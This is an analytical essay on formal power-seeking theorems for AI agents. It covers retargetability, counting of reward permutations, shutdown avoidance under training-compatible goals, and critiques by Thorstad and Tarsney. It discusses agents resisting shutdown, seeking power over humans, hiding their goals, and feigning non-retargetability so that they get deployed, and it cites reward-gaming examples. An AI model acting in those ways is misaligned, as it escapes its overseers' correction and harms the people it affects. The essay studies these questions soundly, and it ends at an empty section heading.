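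Turner's first reply seems stronger to me. Adding a log does not change what an agent does if its goal ignores the log. However, accepting this reply means giving up the idea that we can derive the tendency from the structure of the environment while treating all reward functions alike. We have to say which reward functions are realistic, and the theorem has to hold for those. It may not, because a restricted set of reward functions may not contain the rearrangements the proof requires.

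### More outcomes and more power

Power is different from the number of available outcomes, even if we agree on how to count them. Turner and Tadepalli keep the earlier definition, under which an agent seeks power if it moves to states with a high average optimal value. They connect this to the size of option sets by observing that high-power states can generally reach many other states. The counting theorem itself compares only the two option sets.

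*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, so an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcome lotteries. In the simplest version, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more than 50% likely, but not certain, to choose the more powerful position.

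This definition doesn't rely on relabelling outcomes, but it leaves many positions unranked. At the junction, going right rules out the ghost and going left rules out the fruits, so neither set of lotteries contains the other and neither direction gives more power. If Pac-Man could wait safely and decide later, waiting would give him more power than going either way. The counting theorem can compare left with right only because it allows a cherry to be substituted for the ghost.

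Both approaches measure what an agent can achieve for itself. Turner and colleagues prefer their measure to *empowerment*, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, because they found cases where empowerment gives unintuitive answers. But their own measure gives a strange answer for Dreamland, where an agent scores as very powerful even though it can only count sheep and can never affect anyone outside. Suppose Dreamland has 99 states, and the agent can move to any of them in one step and stay there. With the same random rewards as in the earlier Pac-Man calculation, its power is 0.99, compared with 1/2 for a dead Pac-Man and 2/3 for one who can choose between two fruits.

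Thorstad mainly objects that power in this sense is compatible with almost any goal. An agent might put itself in a better position to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. To argue that AI systems would disempower humanity, one has to show that they would seek enough power over people to cause a catastrophe. An agent can value keeping its options open without valuing this enough to harm everyone else for it. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer other agents to interact with.

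Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In 2021, Turner guessed that, in practice, an AI would reach most of the outcomes that require power by first gaining power over humans. This may be right for a machine that needs land, electricity or computers that people already use, but it depends on how scarce those resources are and who controls them. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can leave the first room and visit the rest of the temple without taking anything from a person, and the ratio n would be just as large.

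## Training processes as retargetable procedures

So far, the agent has received a utility function and applied a decision rule to it. In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a reward function to a training algorithm, which produces the agent's policy. Turner and Tadepalli apply the counting theorem here by treating all of training as the decision procedure. This procedure takes the reward function as its parameter and outputs a probability distribution over policies, since chance affects a neural network's initial weights and which actions the algorithm tries. Every policy leads to some outcome, so training on a given reward function produces the ghost, the cherry and the apple each with some probability, just as a decision rule did.

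Retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. A trained Pac-Man may always turn right, no matter how the reward is changed afterwards. The theorem depends only on how training would have turned out if the rewards had been exchanged beforehand.

### The training criterion

In 2021, Turner gave a condition under which a training process has an orbit-level tendency. Let f(X | u) be the probability that training on the utility function u produces a policy that does something in X. Suppose that the set of utility functions is closed under permutation, and that B contains n copies of A through the involutions φ₁, …, φₙ. The condition is that, for every u and every i,

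f(A | u) ≤ f(φᵢ·A | φᵢ·u).

If we exchange the rewards of A and one of its copies, training must be at least as likely to lead to the copy as it was to lead to A. Turner concluded that, under this condition, the reward functions in every orbit that make training more likely to lead to B than to A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to one.

For EU-determined rules, the two sides are equal. Real training would rarely satisfy an equality, because some outcomes are easier to find than others. The inequality is enough, though, because the chain of comparisons that flipped the choice for EU-determined rules still holds if inequalities in this direction replace its two equalities. The condition therefore allows training to be better at steering Pac-Man towards fruit than towards the ghost, but not the reverse.

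Turner's statement of the criterion has a gap when n is greater than one. Suppose training sometimes produces an aimless Pac-Man, who reaches each of the three outcomes with probability 1/3. That lottery belongs to neither A nor B. Divide the six utility functions into two groups of three, so that every swap leads from one group to the other, as in the odd procedure discussed earlier. In the first group, training leads to the ghost with probability 0.4 and to each fruit with probability 0.1. In the second, it leads to the ghost with probability 0.1 and to each fruit with probability 0.4. The rest of the time, Pac-Man is aimless. Both swaps satisfy the inequality, so the criterion implies that the utility functions for which training is more likely to lead to a fruit than to the ghost outnumber the others two to one, but there are three of each.

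The gap disappears if every trained policy does something in A or B. Otherwise, the copies must also satisfy the inequality, as the corresponding lemma in Turner and Tadepalli requires.

In one respect, the criterion requires less symmetry in the environment than the optimal-policy theorem did. If an agent trains only on the first 50 steps of a task, an asymmetry at step 51 cannot affect what it learns.

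### Two small training processes

Turner illustrated the criterion with *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of how good each action is and revises it after every reward. His agent has three actions, which lead to candy, chocolate and a hug. One outcome gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. All three estimates start at −100, and each reward replaces the estimate for the action taken. The agent explores by the *ε-greedy* method, taking the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise trying one of the others.

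The first action is a random choice. If it pays nothing, its estimate rises from −100 to 0, and the agent prefers it until exploration happens to hit the rewarded action. After 100 steps, the probability that the agent has never tried the rewarded action is

(2/3) × (1 − ε/2)⁹⁹.

The agent fails to learn the rewarded action about 0.4% of the time when ε = 0.1 and about 41% of the time when ε = 0.01. In the second case, it learns each of the other two actions about 20% of the time. However small ε is, swapping the rewards of two actions exactly swaps the probabilities of learning them, so the process satisfies the criterion with equality. For any two actions, the ways of assigning the rewards that make the agent more likely to learn one of those two than the third therefore outnumber those that do the opposite by at least two to one.

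Turner and Tadepalli analyse a similar process for the five first actions in Montezuma's Revenge, where A contains only "down". This is a *bandit* problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. They claim that training is 4-retargetable from "down" to the other actions after T = 100 trials, whatever the starting estimates. Their argument relies on a lower bound for the probability of learning the best action:

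1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ.

The reasoning is that exploration tries any given action with probability ε/4 per trial, and a single try reveals its true payoff. The proof treats the bound as approximately 1 without fixing ε. At T = 100, the bound is about 0.92 for ε = 0.1 but only about 0.22 for ε = 0.01. To flip the choice by this route, training must learn the best action more than half the time. At T = 100, the bound guarantees this only if ε exceeds about 0.028. With ε = 0.01, the guarantee requires at least 277 trials.

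The proof also assumes that if all five actions give the same reward, training is equally likely to settle on each of them. This symmetry holds if the starting estimates are equal and the agent breaks ties at random. The ratio of four to one then follows from the symmetry alone, even if the agent never explores. If the starting estimates differ, the symmetry fails and the agent has to explore enough to compensate.

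For example, suppose the payoffs are 1 to 5 in some order, which gives 120 possible assignments. The counts below follow from the algorithm's definition at T = 100.

| Starting estimates | ε | Favour "down" | Favour the other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.1 | 24 | 96 |
| All 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 120 |
| "Down" 10, the rest 0 | 0.1 | 24 | 96 |
| "Down" 10, the rest 0 | 0.01 | 72 | 48 |

In the last row, the agent tries "down" first, finds that its reward is more than 0, and seldom tries anything else. If the reward for "down" is 3, two other actions have higher rewards, but the agent misses both 61% of the time.

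Even with a lot of exploration, the 4-retargetability claim still fails when payoffs tie. Suppose "down" and "jump" both have a payoff of 10, the other actions have a payoff of 0, and the agent's estimate for "down" again starts at 10. With ε = 0.1, there is an 8% chance that the agent never tries "jump". Otherwise it is indifferent between the two, so it ends up with "down" 54% of the time. Swapping the two payoffs changes nothing. Of the ten ways to place two 10s among five actions, four favour "down" and six favour the others, which is well short of four to one. The claim needs either equal starting estimates or both unequal payoffs and enough exploration.

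### What an algorithm never finds cannot redirect it

In a large environment, exploration is the main obstacle to retargeting. Turner and Tadepalli use the example of DQN, a 2015 algorithm that does Q-learning with a neural network. DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge in published results, so they infer that it never picked up the first key. Suppose we train it on a reward with separate weights for keys, swords, torches and amulets, as in the item-based example of the previous section. DQN never obtains any item, so it receives zero reward at every step whatever the four weights are. All choices of weights therefore produce the same training data and behaviour, and swapping the weights cannot get the agent out of the first room.

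Every such reward function therefore has the same effect on DQN as the constant zero function, which no permutation changes. Turner and Tadepalli exclude the zero function when they discuss better algorithms, because an agent without any reward tends to stay where it is.

In 2021, Turner described a more extreme case. Suppose there are a trillion actions, of which two lead to chocolate and the rest are split between candy and a hug. A random search would need about half a trillion tries on average to find the chocolate. An agent that takes the best outcome it has found will therefore in practice choose between candy and the hug, even though chocolate is available. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, three lead it to choose candy and three lead it to choose the hug.

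Designers often help an algorithm explore by *shaping* the reward, which means rewarding progress along the way. Rearranging a shaped reward usually removes this help. For example, suppose a simple learner starts at the first of 100 cells in a row, with rewards rising from 1 to 100, and moves on only while the next cell has a higher reward. It reaches the last cell. If the rewards are shuffled, it gets past the fifth cell only when the first six rewards are in increasing order, which has a one in 720 chance. Across all possible shuffles, a maximiser would end in the last 95 cells 19 times as often as in the first five, but this learner ends in the first five 719 times as often as in the last 95.

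Turner and Tadepalli contrasted DQN with Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. Turner and Tadepalli expected it to be far more retargetable than DQN, since it could find the items in other rooms and record how to get to them. They inferred this from its score on the ordinary game and did not train it on rearranged rewards.

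### Exploration since 2022

The usual way to encourage exploration is *intrinsic motivation*, a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still described Montezuma's Revenge as a game in which most such methods fail to score at all. The paper's method scored within 20 million steps, while RND, an older method, took 50 million. However, published scores for RND and two later methods range from about 8,000 to 14,500 points. Longer training probably explains part of the difference between reports.

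*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a method that has done much better without training a policy during exploration. Many copies of the game run in short bursts of mostly random play. After each burst, the algorithm picks the surviving copy with the highest score, or the one in the least familiar state if scores are tied, and restarts the dead copies from that copy's state. A second stage trains a policy on the best trajectories, starting near the end of each one and gradually moving the starting point earlier. The resulting policies averaged 196,312 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore without game-specific knowledge. The worst of ten runs scored 130,501. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the preference for unfamiliar states, exploration failed.

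They also trained a simulated robot hand to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. In the final training stage, they rewarded only success. The positions of the ball and the target changed between episodes, and the policy succeeded 95% of the time from camera images alone. This comes closer to redirecting an agent than achieving a high score does, because one trained policy pursued many targets. A *goal-conditioned* policy takes the goal as an input and can be retargetable without further training. The range of targets was narrow, though, since each was a place to put the same ball.

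Other work gives a more modest picture. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) tests agents in mazes, three of which have two possible goals, but gives every method a novelty bonus in addition to the reward for reaching a goal. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) includes a taxi task with eight possible destinations and a reward only on delivery, and notes that an agent exploring at random is unlikely ever to receive it. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still tests its agent on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, with 100 points for the key and 300 for opening a door.

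The 2022 example is therefore out of date about what algorithms can do in this game, but Mhammedi and Cohan still call efficient exploration a major unsolved problem. Their method also needs to reset the game to earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical for a physical machine. Turner had made the same point about danger, arguing that the real world has no resets, so an agent that takes power there will not have practised it there.

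### Are more capable algorithms more retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that training processes are retargetable. In one example, the reward is 1 in the starting state of Montezuma's Revenge and 0 everywhere else, so any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If we swap the rewards of the starting and final states, only an algorithm that can find the end will learn to go there. They thought most algorithms of 2022 would fail to do so, and they attributed the lack of danger from trained agents at that time to the same limitation. Turner made a similar prediction about Minecraft agents rewarded for ending up in a particular part of the map. Weak agents would wander near the start. Because most of the map is far away, competent agents would tend to tame a horse or travel through the Nether, where each block covers eight in the ordinary world.

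This fits the earlier result that maximising better doesn't change the average probability of survival when the outcomes stay fixed. But a better training algorithm can raise that average by adding outcomes that the agent can reach only if it survives.

But the conjecture is nearly true by definition if a "capable" algorithm is one that can learn many different tasks. It is substantive only if we measure capability in another way, such as by the score on one task, and then it can be false. A program that replays a memorised solution to Montezuma's Revenge would score very well, but nobody could redirect it.

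In the Atari games, Mhammedi and Cohan's search method counts the loss of a life as failure and discards the copies that die. Applied unchanged at Pac-Man's junction, it would never keep a trajectory that ends at the ghost, even if the ghost were worth 10, so it would choose a fruit under all six utility functions. The rule against dying makes the search more efficient but also makes it impossible to redirect towards death. The agent's survival would then come from this built-in bias rather than from the reward function. The designers can change the bias, as Mhammedi and Cohan did for Montezuma's Revenge when they added another kind of failure to stop the search from exploiting a newly discovered bug in the game.

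One could test the conjecture directly by training several algorithms on the same set of rearranged rewards and comparing how often their behaviour follows the rearrangement. Turner pointed out in 2021 that this makes his criterion testable in simulation. He added that policies that are sophisticated enough might pretend not to be retargetable so that people would deploy them.

### From unlimited to finite training

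Some algorithms provably learn an optimal policy if they run forever. One is Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and action, given a finite environment and suitable exploration. Turner and Tadepalli would like to conclude that such algorithms already have the tendencies of optimal policies after a finite time. They conjecture that if a sequence of procedures p₁, p₂, … converges to one that favours B by n to one, then under "rather mild conditions" every procedure from some point onwards does too.

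This is easy to prove within a single orbit without ties. The orbit has finitely many members, and on each one the limiting procedure favours one side by some margin. Once the finite procedure differs from the limiting one by less than half that margin on every member, it favours the same side.

With unlimited training on the bandit with two payoffs of 10, the agent is indifferent between "down" and "jump", so the four arrangements that had favoured "down" become ties, which aren't counted. The remaining six favour the other actions, which satisfies the relation for any n. But after any finite number of trials, "down" still leads the other actions by (1 − ε/4)ᵀ in those four arrangements, so the count remains six to four.

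Very small differences in utility are also a problem. *Value iteration* computes the value of each state by looking one step further ahead on each pass. Suppose Pac-Man receives his outcome's reward on every step, but a fruit takes one step longer to reach than the ghost, and there is no discounting. If the ghost is worth 10 − g and the best fruit 10, then after t passes the ghost's computed value is (10 − g)t and the fruit's is 10(t − 1). The ghost's value is higher until t reaches 10/g, which takes 100 passes for g = 0.1 and 10,000 for g = 0.001. Until then, the ghost has the highest value in four of the six arrangements of 10, 10 − g and 0, compared with two in the limit. So no single number of passes is enough for all utility functions. The conjecture must at least restrict ties and require some minimum difference between utilities.

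Neither repair would make it very informative about large-scale training. An algorithm that finds the chocolate only after half a trillion tries still satisfies a theorem about behavior in the limit, but nobody will run it for that long.

### Reward as a signal, and what the policy pursues

The optimal-policy theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal. Turner argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay that Turner and Tadepalli summarise in a footnote. In many algorithms, especially *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly, the reward determines how training changes the network. If a sequence of actions earns more reward than expected, the update makes those actions more likely in similar situations. The network need not represent the reward or try to obtain it. After training, it has whatever habits or aims the updates produced,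 and these may lead it away from reward in situations that didn't come up in training.

Suppose we train Pac-Man with the ghost worth 10 and always on the left, and he learns to turn left every time. We can't tell from training whether he learned to head for the ghost or just to turn left. If we then put the ghost on the right, only a Pac-Man that learned to head for the ghost will follow it.

This argument does not affect the counting theorem, which makes no assumptions about goals. The theorem applies to any training process that takes in a reward function and produces behaviour, provided that exchanging rewards redirects the behaviour in the required way. For optimal policies, this condition follows from the definition of optimality, but whether trained policies meet it is an empirical question. Exchanging rewards may redirect Pac-Man at a junction where he trained but not at one he has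 never seen. If training never visits either of two states, exchanging their rewards has no effect on the policy.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give a highly capable agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. That would restore the link between reward and behaviour in new situations, but no theorem supports it. Turner later said that both papers mistakenly treat reward as the goal, the optimal-policy paper very strongly and the retargetability paper less so.

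### Goals compatible with training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind, assumes that a trained agent learns a goal that works like a reward function but may differ from the training reward. This learned goal is the parameter in the counting theorem. Θ contains only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which Krakovna and Kramar call the *training-compatible goal set*. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible with the agent's behaviour. An agent that has learned to reach the end will run past a coin placed elsewhere.

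Restricting Θ in this way can leave the count unchanged or reverse it. Suppose that, at the junction, a maximiser's learned goal must be one of the six utility functions.

| Behaviour in training | Compatible goals | Favour fruits / ghost |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 6 | 4 / 2 |
| Chose the cherry over the apple, with no ghost available | 3 | 2 / 1 |
| Chose the cherry, with all three available | 2 | 2 / 0 |
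| Chose the ghost, with all three available | 2 | 0 / 2 |

If training never involves the ghost, we learn nothing about how much the agent values it, and the two-to-one ratio remains. The ratio no longer applies if the agent accepts death during training, because this shows that it prefers the ghost to surviving.

Krakovna and Kramar prove a general version of the second row. A trained agent is in a state where one action shuts it down, and neither this state nor the shutdown state occurred in training. If the agent shuts down, it receives the shutdown state's reward once. If it avoids shutdown, it may reach a state that it can revisit forever. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the revisitable state turns a goal for which shutdown was optimal into one for which it isn't, if the expected number of visits to the revisitable state, with later visits discounted, is greater than one.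 Each state that meets this condition gives one permutation. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

The number n depends on the discount rate. Suppose the new state opens onto a long corridor where the agent can stop and stay at any point. A place k steps away has a discounted visit count of γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the nearest 22 places qualify, which gives a share of about 96%. With γ = 0.99, the nearest 459 qualify, and the share is about 99.8%.

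Much of this tendency comes from how the model rewards shutdown. In the earlier examples, Pac-Man kept receiving the ghost's reward forever after dying. If he receives it only once, while a fruit gives its reward on every step and γ is 0.9, a fruit with reward 5 is worth five times as much as a ghost with reward 10. He then survives under all six utility functions. The theorem also requires that no reward be negative. If the three rewards are −3, −2 and −1, the best fruit's discounted total is ten times its per-step reward, and Pac-Man prefers the ghost under all six functions because dying ends the negative rewards.

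Admissibility raises a further difficulty. Krakovna and Kramar argue that exchanging rewards among unseen states keeps a goal compatible with training, because it doesn't change any reward the agent received there. But suppose the training area had a door that the agent never opened, and the new state lies behind it. If a goal places an enormous reward behind the door, opening it would have been optimal. The agent didn't open it, so that goal doesn't fit its behaviour if we judge optimality by everything the agent could have reached. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no path leads from the new state back to the training states, but this doesn't rule out such a door. The exchange is guaranteed to keep the goal compatible with training only if there is also no path from the training states to the new state, or if compatibility depends only on the rewards the agent collected.

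*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as "analytic, not experimental" and says it replaces the idealisation of optimality with one about compatible goals. That is mostly right, although the agent still acts optimally for the goal it has learned. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* objects more broadly that theorems of this kind give only limited support to the idea that power is useful for a *wide* range of goals if they rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment. The figure of n/(n + 1) is a share of the compatible goals, and Krakovna and Kramar turn it into a probability by assuming that training picks one of those goals uniformly at random.

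## What "most parameters" says about the parameter actually chosen

Krakovna and Kramar turn a count into a probability by assuming that training picks uniformly among the compatible goals. The counting theorem doesn't include that assumption or assign a probability to any parameter.

The theorem shows that in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. The stronger claim that a parameter drawn from some probability distribution will probably favour B requires an assumption about that distribution. The claim that matters for safety is that the parameter a developer actually uses will favour B. Predicting this also requires evidence that the assumption describes how developers choose parameters.

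### From a count to a probability

A distribution over parameters is *symmetric* if permuting the entries of a parameter never changes how likely it is. A symmetric distribution can still favour some kinds of goal over others. For example, it might always give one randomly chosen outcome a utility of 10 and the rest 0.

For symmetric distributions, the count does give a probability. Suppose we draw a parameter θ and then shuffle its entries with a random permutation, each permutation being equally likely. The shuffled parameter has the same distribution as θ, because no permutation changes that distribution. But once we know θ, the shuffled parameter is equally likely to be any member of θ's orbit, so by the counting theorem it is at least n times as likely to favour B as to favour A. This is true whatever θ was, so it is also true on average:

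P(the parameter favours B) ≥ n × P(the parameter favours A).

The probability of favouring A is therefore at most 1/(n + 1).

Without symmetry, the conclusion can reverse. The table gives two distributions over the six utility functions at Pac-Man's junction.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | A maximiser chooses | Symmetric | Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | 1/6 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | 1/6 | 0.40 |
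| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | 1/6 | 0.05 |

The count is four to two in favour of the fruits in both cases, but under the skewed distribution a maximiser goes to the ghost 80% of the time.

A large n partly offsets skew. If no member of an orbit is more than r times as likely as any other, the odds in favour of B are at least n/r to one. In the skewed column, r is 8 and n is 2, so the bound is one to four, which matches the odds in the table. With n = 1,000 and the same r, the odds would be at least 125 to one.

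But deliberate choice can produce a skew that grows with n. If there are a thousand ways to survive and one way to die, and a developer gives death the highest utility with probability 0.8, a maximiser dies with probability 0.8. Adding another thousand ways to survive doesn't change that probability.

Even with a symmetric distribution, the probability that a parameter *favours* survival can differ from the probability that the agent survives. Under the earlier example rule, the agent always picks the ghost when it is worth 10 and picks it 49% of the time otherwise. Two thirds of the utility functions favour the fruits, but the agent goes to the ghost 66% of the time on average. An EU-determined rule cannot produce this result at the junction, because any such rule picks the ghost one third of the time on average.

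### Why distributions over utility functions don't close the gap

In the extension to uncertain utility functions, Turner and Tadepalli still count rearrangements, now of whole distributions over utility functions, so the extension does not supply the missing probability.

The skewed distribution gives the ghost the 10 with probability 0.8 and each fruit with probability 0.1. Rearranging it produces two more distributions, one that usually gives the 10 to the cherry and another that usually gives it to the apple. A maximiser is more likely to choose a fruit than the ghost under two of the three distributions, as the extended theorem requires. But if the designer's distribution is the original one, the agent will probably choose the ghost and die.

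We could assign probabilities to the three distributions. The overall distribution is then symmetric only if the three are equally likely, in which case the ghost has the 10 with probability (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or one third. Adding further levels of uncertainty only moves the symmetry assumption to a higher level.

The extended theorem is weaker than the shuffling argument when a distribution is already symmetric. Rearranging such a distribution leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has a single member. The theorem then implies only that B is at least as likely as A on average, and this conclusion no longer includes the ratio n.

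### The objection from deliberate choice

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. Turner and colleagues assume only that an agent has some reward function, and they prove that rearranging a desirable one produces many undesirable ones. But we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will make. If we ignore those choices, Thorstad argues, we learn at most that designers should use some judgment. Choosing a good reward function may be hard, but that needs a separate argument.

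Thorstad mainly objects to the optimal-policy theorem, but his objection applies just as well to retargetability. A procedure is retargetable if a different parameter would redirect it, and he asks whether anybody is likely to give it that parameter.

Thorstad's 2026 paper develops the point with an agent that can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. The agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0, so it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 2s would send it left, and swapping it with one of the 1s would send it right. But the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad suggests that the swaps matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values, in which case we were lucky to get an agent that shuts down.

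He doubts that this is generally true. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would prefer robbery, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have become a person with those values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 doesn't make this more plausible, although 18 of the 24 rearrangements now rank a crime highest.

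Flint's requirement that the change be microscopic would have partly answered this objection. Without that requirement, the theorem doesn't measure how close two parameters are in practice. Swapping two numbers in a list is easy, but the process that produced the list may be very unlikely to produce the swapped version.

The old lady example shows that a count of rearrangements isn't a probability. It is less convincing as a reason to expect good values from AI systems, because we have long experience of how people turn out when they grow up in ordinary circumstances and nothing comparable for superintelligent agents. Thorstad argues that such an agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent could reach that conclusion and still not act on it. Thorstad acknowledges this in his 2024 paper but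 leaves it to his opponents to show that the agent would lack the motivation.

Thorstad points out that an agent may value its options without being willing to cause a catastrophe for them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The same may be true of an agent with the parameter the developer chose.

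### Can developers foresee what an objective will produce?

One reply is that deliberate choice gives little protection if developers can't predict the result. Thorstad himself reviews evidence of this problem. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, later collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Such failures can be hard to detect in complex systems, especially if an agent has a reason to hide its goals.

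On this reply, the parameter is the goal that the agent learns, as in Krakovna and Kramar's model. To see how much the count then contributes, suppose a developer wants the agent to accept shutdown and gives death the highest utility. With probability ε, training goes wrong and the agent acquires a random rearrangement of the intended utilities instead. If there are n ways to survive and one way to die, and no two utilities are equal, a maximiser survives against the developer's wishes with probability

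ε × n/(n + 1).

With ε = 0.1, the risk is about 6.7% for n = 2 and just under 10% for n = 1,000. Multiplying the ways to survive by 500 raises the risk by only half, and no increase in n can raise it above ε. The risk depends mostly on how often training goes wrong, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The assumption that failures are random rearrangements is also doubtful. The agent that collected keys had learned something closely related to its task. If most failures are like this, we can't learn how often they lead to power-seeking by counting all possible rearrangements. They could lead to it more often than random ones would. The keys were useful only for opening chests, and the agent came to pursue them anyway. If agents often come to value whatever was useful during training, they may come to value resources in general. This is a better reason for concern than the count, but it depends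 on how training works, not on the number of outcomes.

Thorstad accepts that some errors of this kind will escape detection. He argues that a catastrophe would require much larger errors, in which an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or values something else so highly that it outweighs this harm. He finds no existing example that comes close, notes that many involve very simple systems, and expects training on a wider range of situations to make such errors rarer. He also reports that a language model, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer curing cancer, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how an agent would act.

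The reply therefore shows that a developer's good intentions don't guarantee how an agent will behave, but it doesn't make the count of parameters an estimate of the risk.

### Does the count shift the burden of proof?

Another reply is that we can use the count to decide who has to provide evidence, even if it doesn't give the answer. Christian Tarsney similarly argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that if most possible goals lead agents to seek power, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and alignment is hard to verify before deployment, then we shouldn't be *extremely* confident that a new agent won't seek power. He isn't sure how much weight to give the wider case for catastrophic risk, since alignment may not be hard.

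We can quantify this burden. Suppose we start from a symmetric distribution in which the odds are n to one that the agent favours B rather than A. We then get evidence, such as a test result, that is L times as likely if the agent favours A as if it favours B. The odds become L to n in favour of A. If L is 20, they are ten to one for A when n = 2, but still 50 to one for B when n = 1,000, so the developer would need much stronger evidence in the second case.

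The starting odds are the weak point because they depend on how we count outcomes. If Pac-Man can choose among ten death screens and two fruit screens, we start at five to one in favour of death, and anyone who claims that he will survive has the burden of proof. The amount of evidence a developer must provide shouldn't depend on how many game-over screens a programmer drew. It is also hard to justify starting from complete ignorance when we know that a person chose the objective for a purpose.

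It is easier to defend the weaker claim that many ordinary goals can lead an agent to stay in operation. A developer therefore can't infer that an agent will accept shutdown just because nobody asked it to resist. This is a good reason to test for resistance, but it doesn't show how likely resistance is. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove that we will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world. They add that we may even want the tendency in an aligned agent. For example, a robot that makes maps should prevent itself from being deactivated.

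### Power for agents with random goals

Tarsney also tries to explain more generally why agents would converge on power, and he states his symmetry assumption openly. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of at least three outcomes. It maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from an unknown symmetric distribution. The distribution doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance, but it gives zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally, because an agent that did so would have no goals. Tarsney calls this a random agent. The randomness represents our ignorance about an agent's goals, and he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

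Unlike the earlier theorems, his results don't assume that utility is a sum of rewards over time or that the environment has a special structure. On the other hand, they apply only to maximisers. Tarsney compares four ways of making precise what it means to have a wider range of outcome lotteries, and so more power:

| Position X gives more power than Y if X offers … | Given the choice, a random agent picks X … |
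|---|---|
| all of Y's lotteries and at least one more | more than half the time, but not always |
| all of Y's lotteries, with room to alter each one slightly in every direction | with probability 1 |
| relabelled copies of all of Y's lotteries and at least one more lottery | at least half the time |
| relabelled copies of all of Y's lotteries, with room to alter each copy slightly in every direction | more than half the time, but not always |

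The second row gives certainty because any agent with a preference can use the extra room to shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Such an agent would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to gain the more powerful position. With some idealisation, survival gives more power than death in the sense of the first row, since a living agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a dead one can do. Tarsney concedes that real options rarely meet the conditions in the first two rows, because most choices close off some possibilities.

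The third row guarantees only "at least half", as one of Tarsney's examples shows when we apply it to Pac-Man. Going up gives the ghost a probability of 1/2, the cherry 1/3 and the apple 1/6. Going down offers two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) in the same order. The first is a relabelled copy of the lottery for going up, and the second is extra. Both differ from the lottery for going up only by moving probability from the ghost to the cherry, so a maximiser goes down exactly when it prefers the cherry to the ghost. The six utility functions therefore split three to three, because the extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

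Tarsney also proves that no ranking of *all* positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in this way. Suppose one position lets Pac-Man eliminate any one of the three outcomes, leaving the other two equally likely, and another lets him raise any one outcome to a probability of 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. The table gives the best expected utility he can get from each position.

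| Utilities, in any order | Eliminate one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 5 | 6 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Every rearrangement within an orbit leads to the same choice of position, but the choice can differ between orbits. A symmetric distribution can put nearly all its weight on either type of agent, so symmetry alone can't determine which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

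The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser can do better than that, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be more informative about agents that could come close to controlling everything than about agents among many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. Power in his sense doesn't always come at other people's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings.

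### Comparisons that run in a circle

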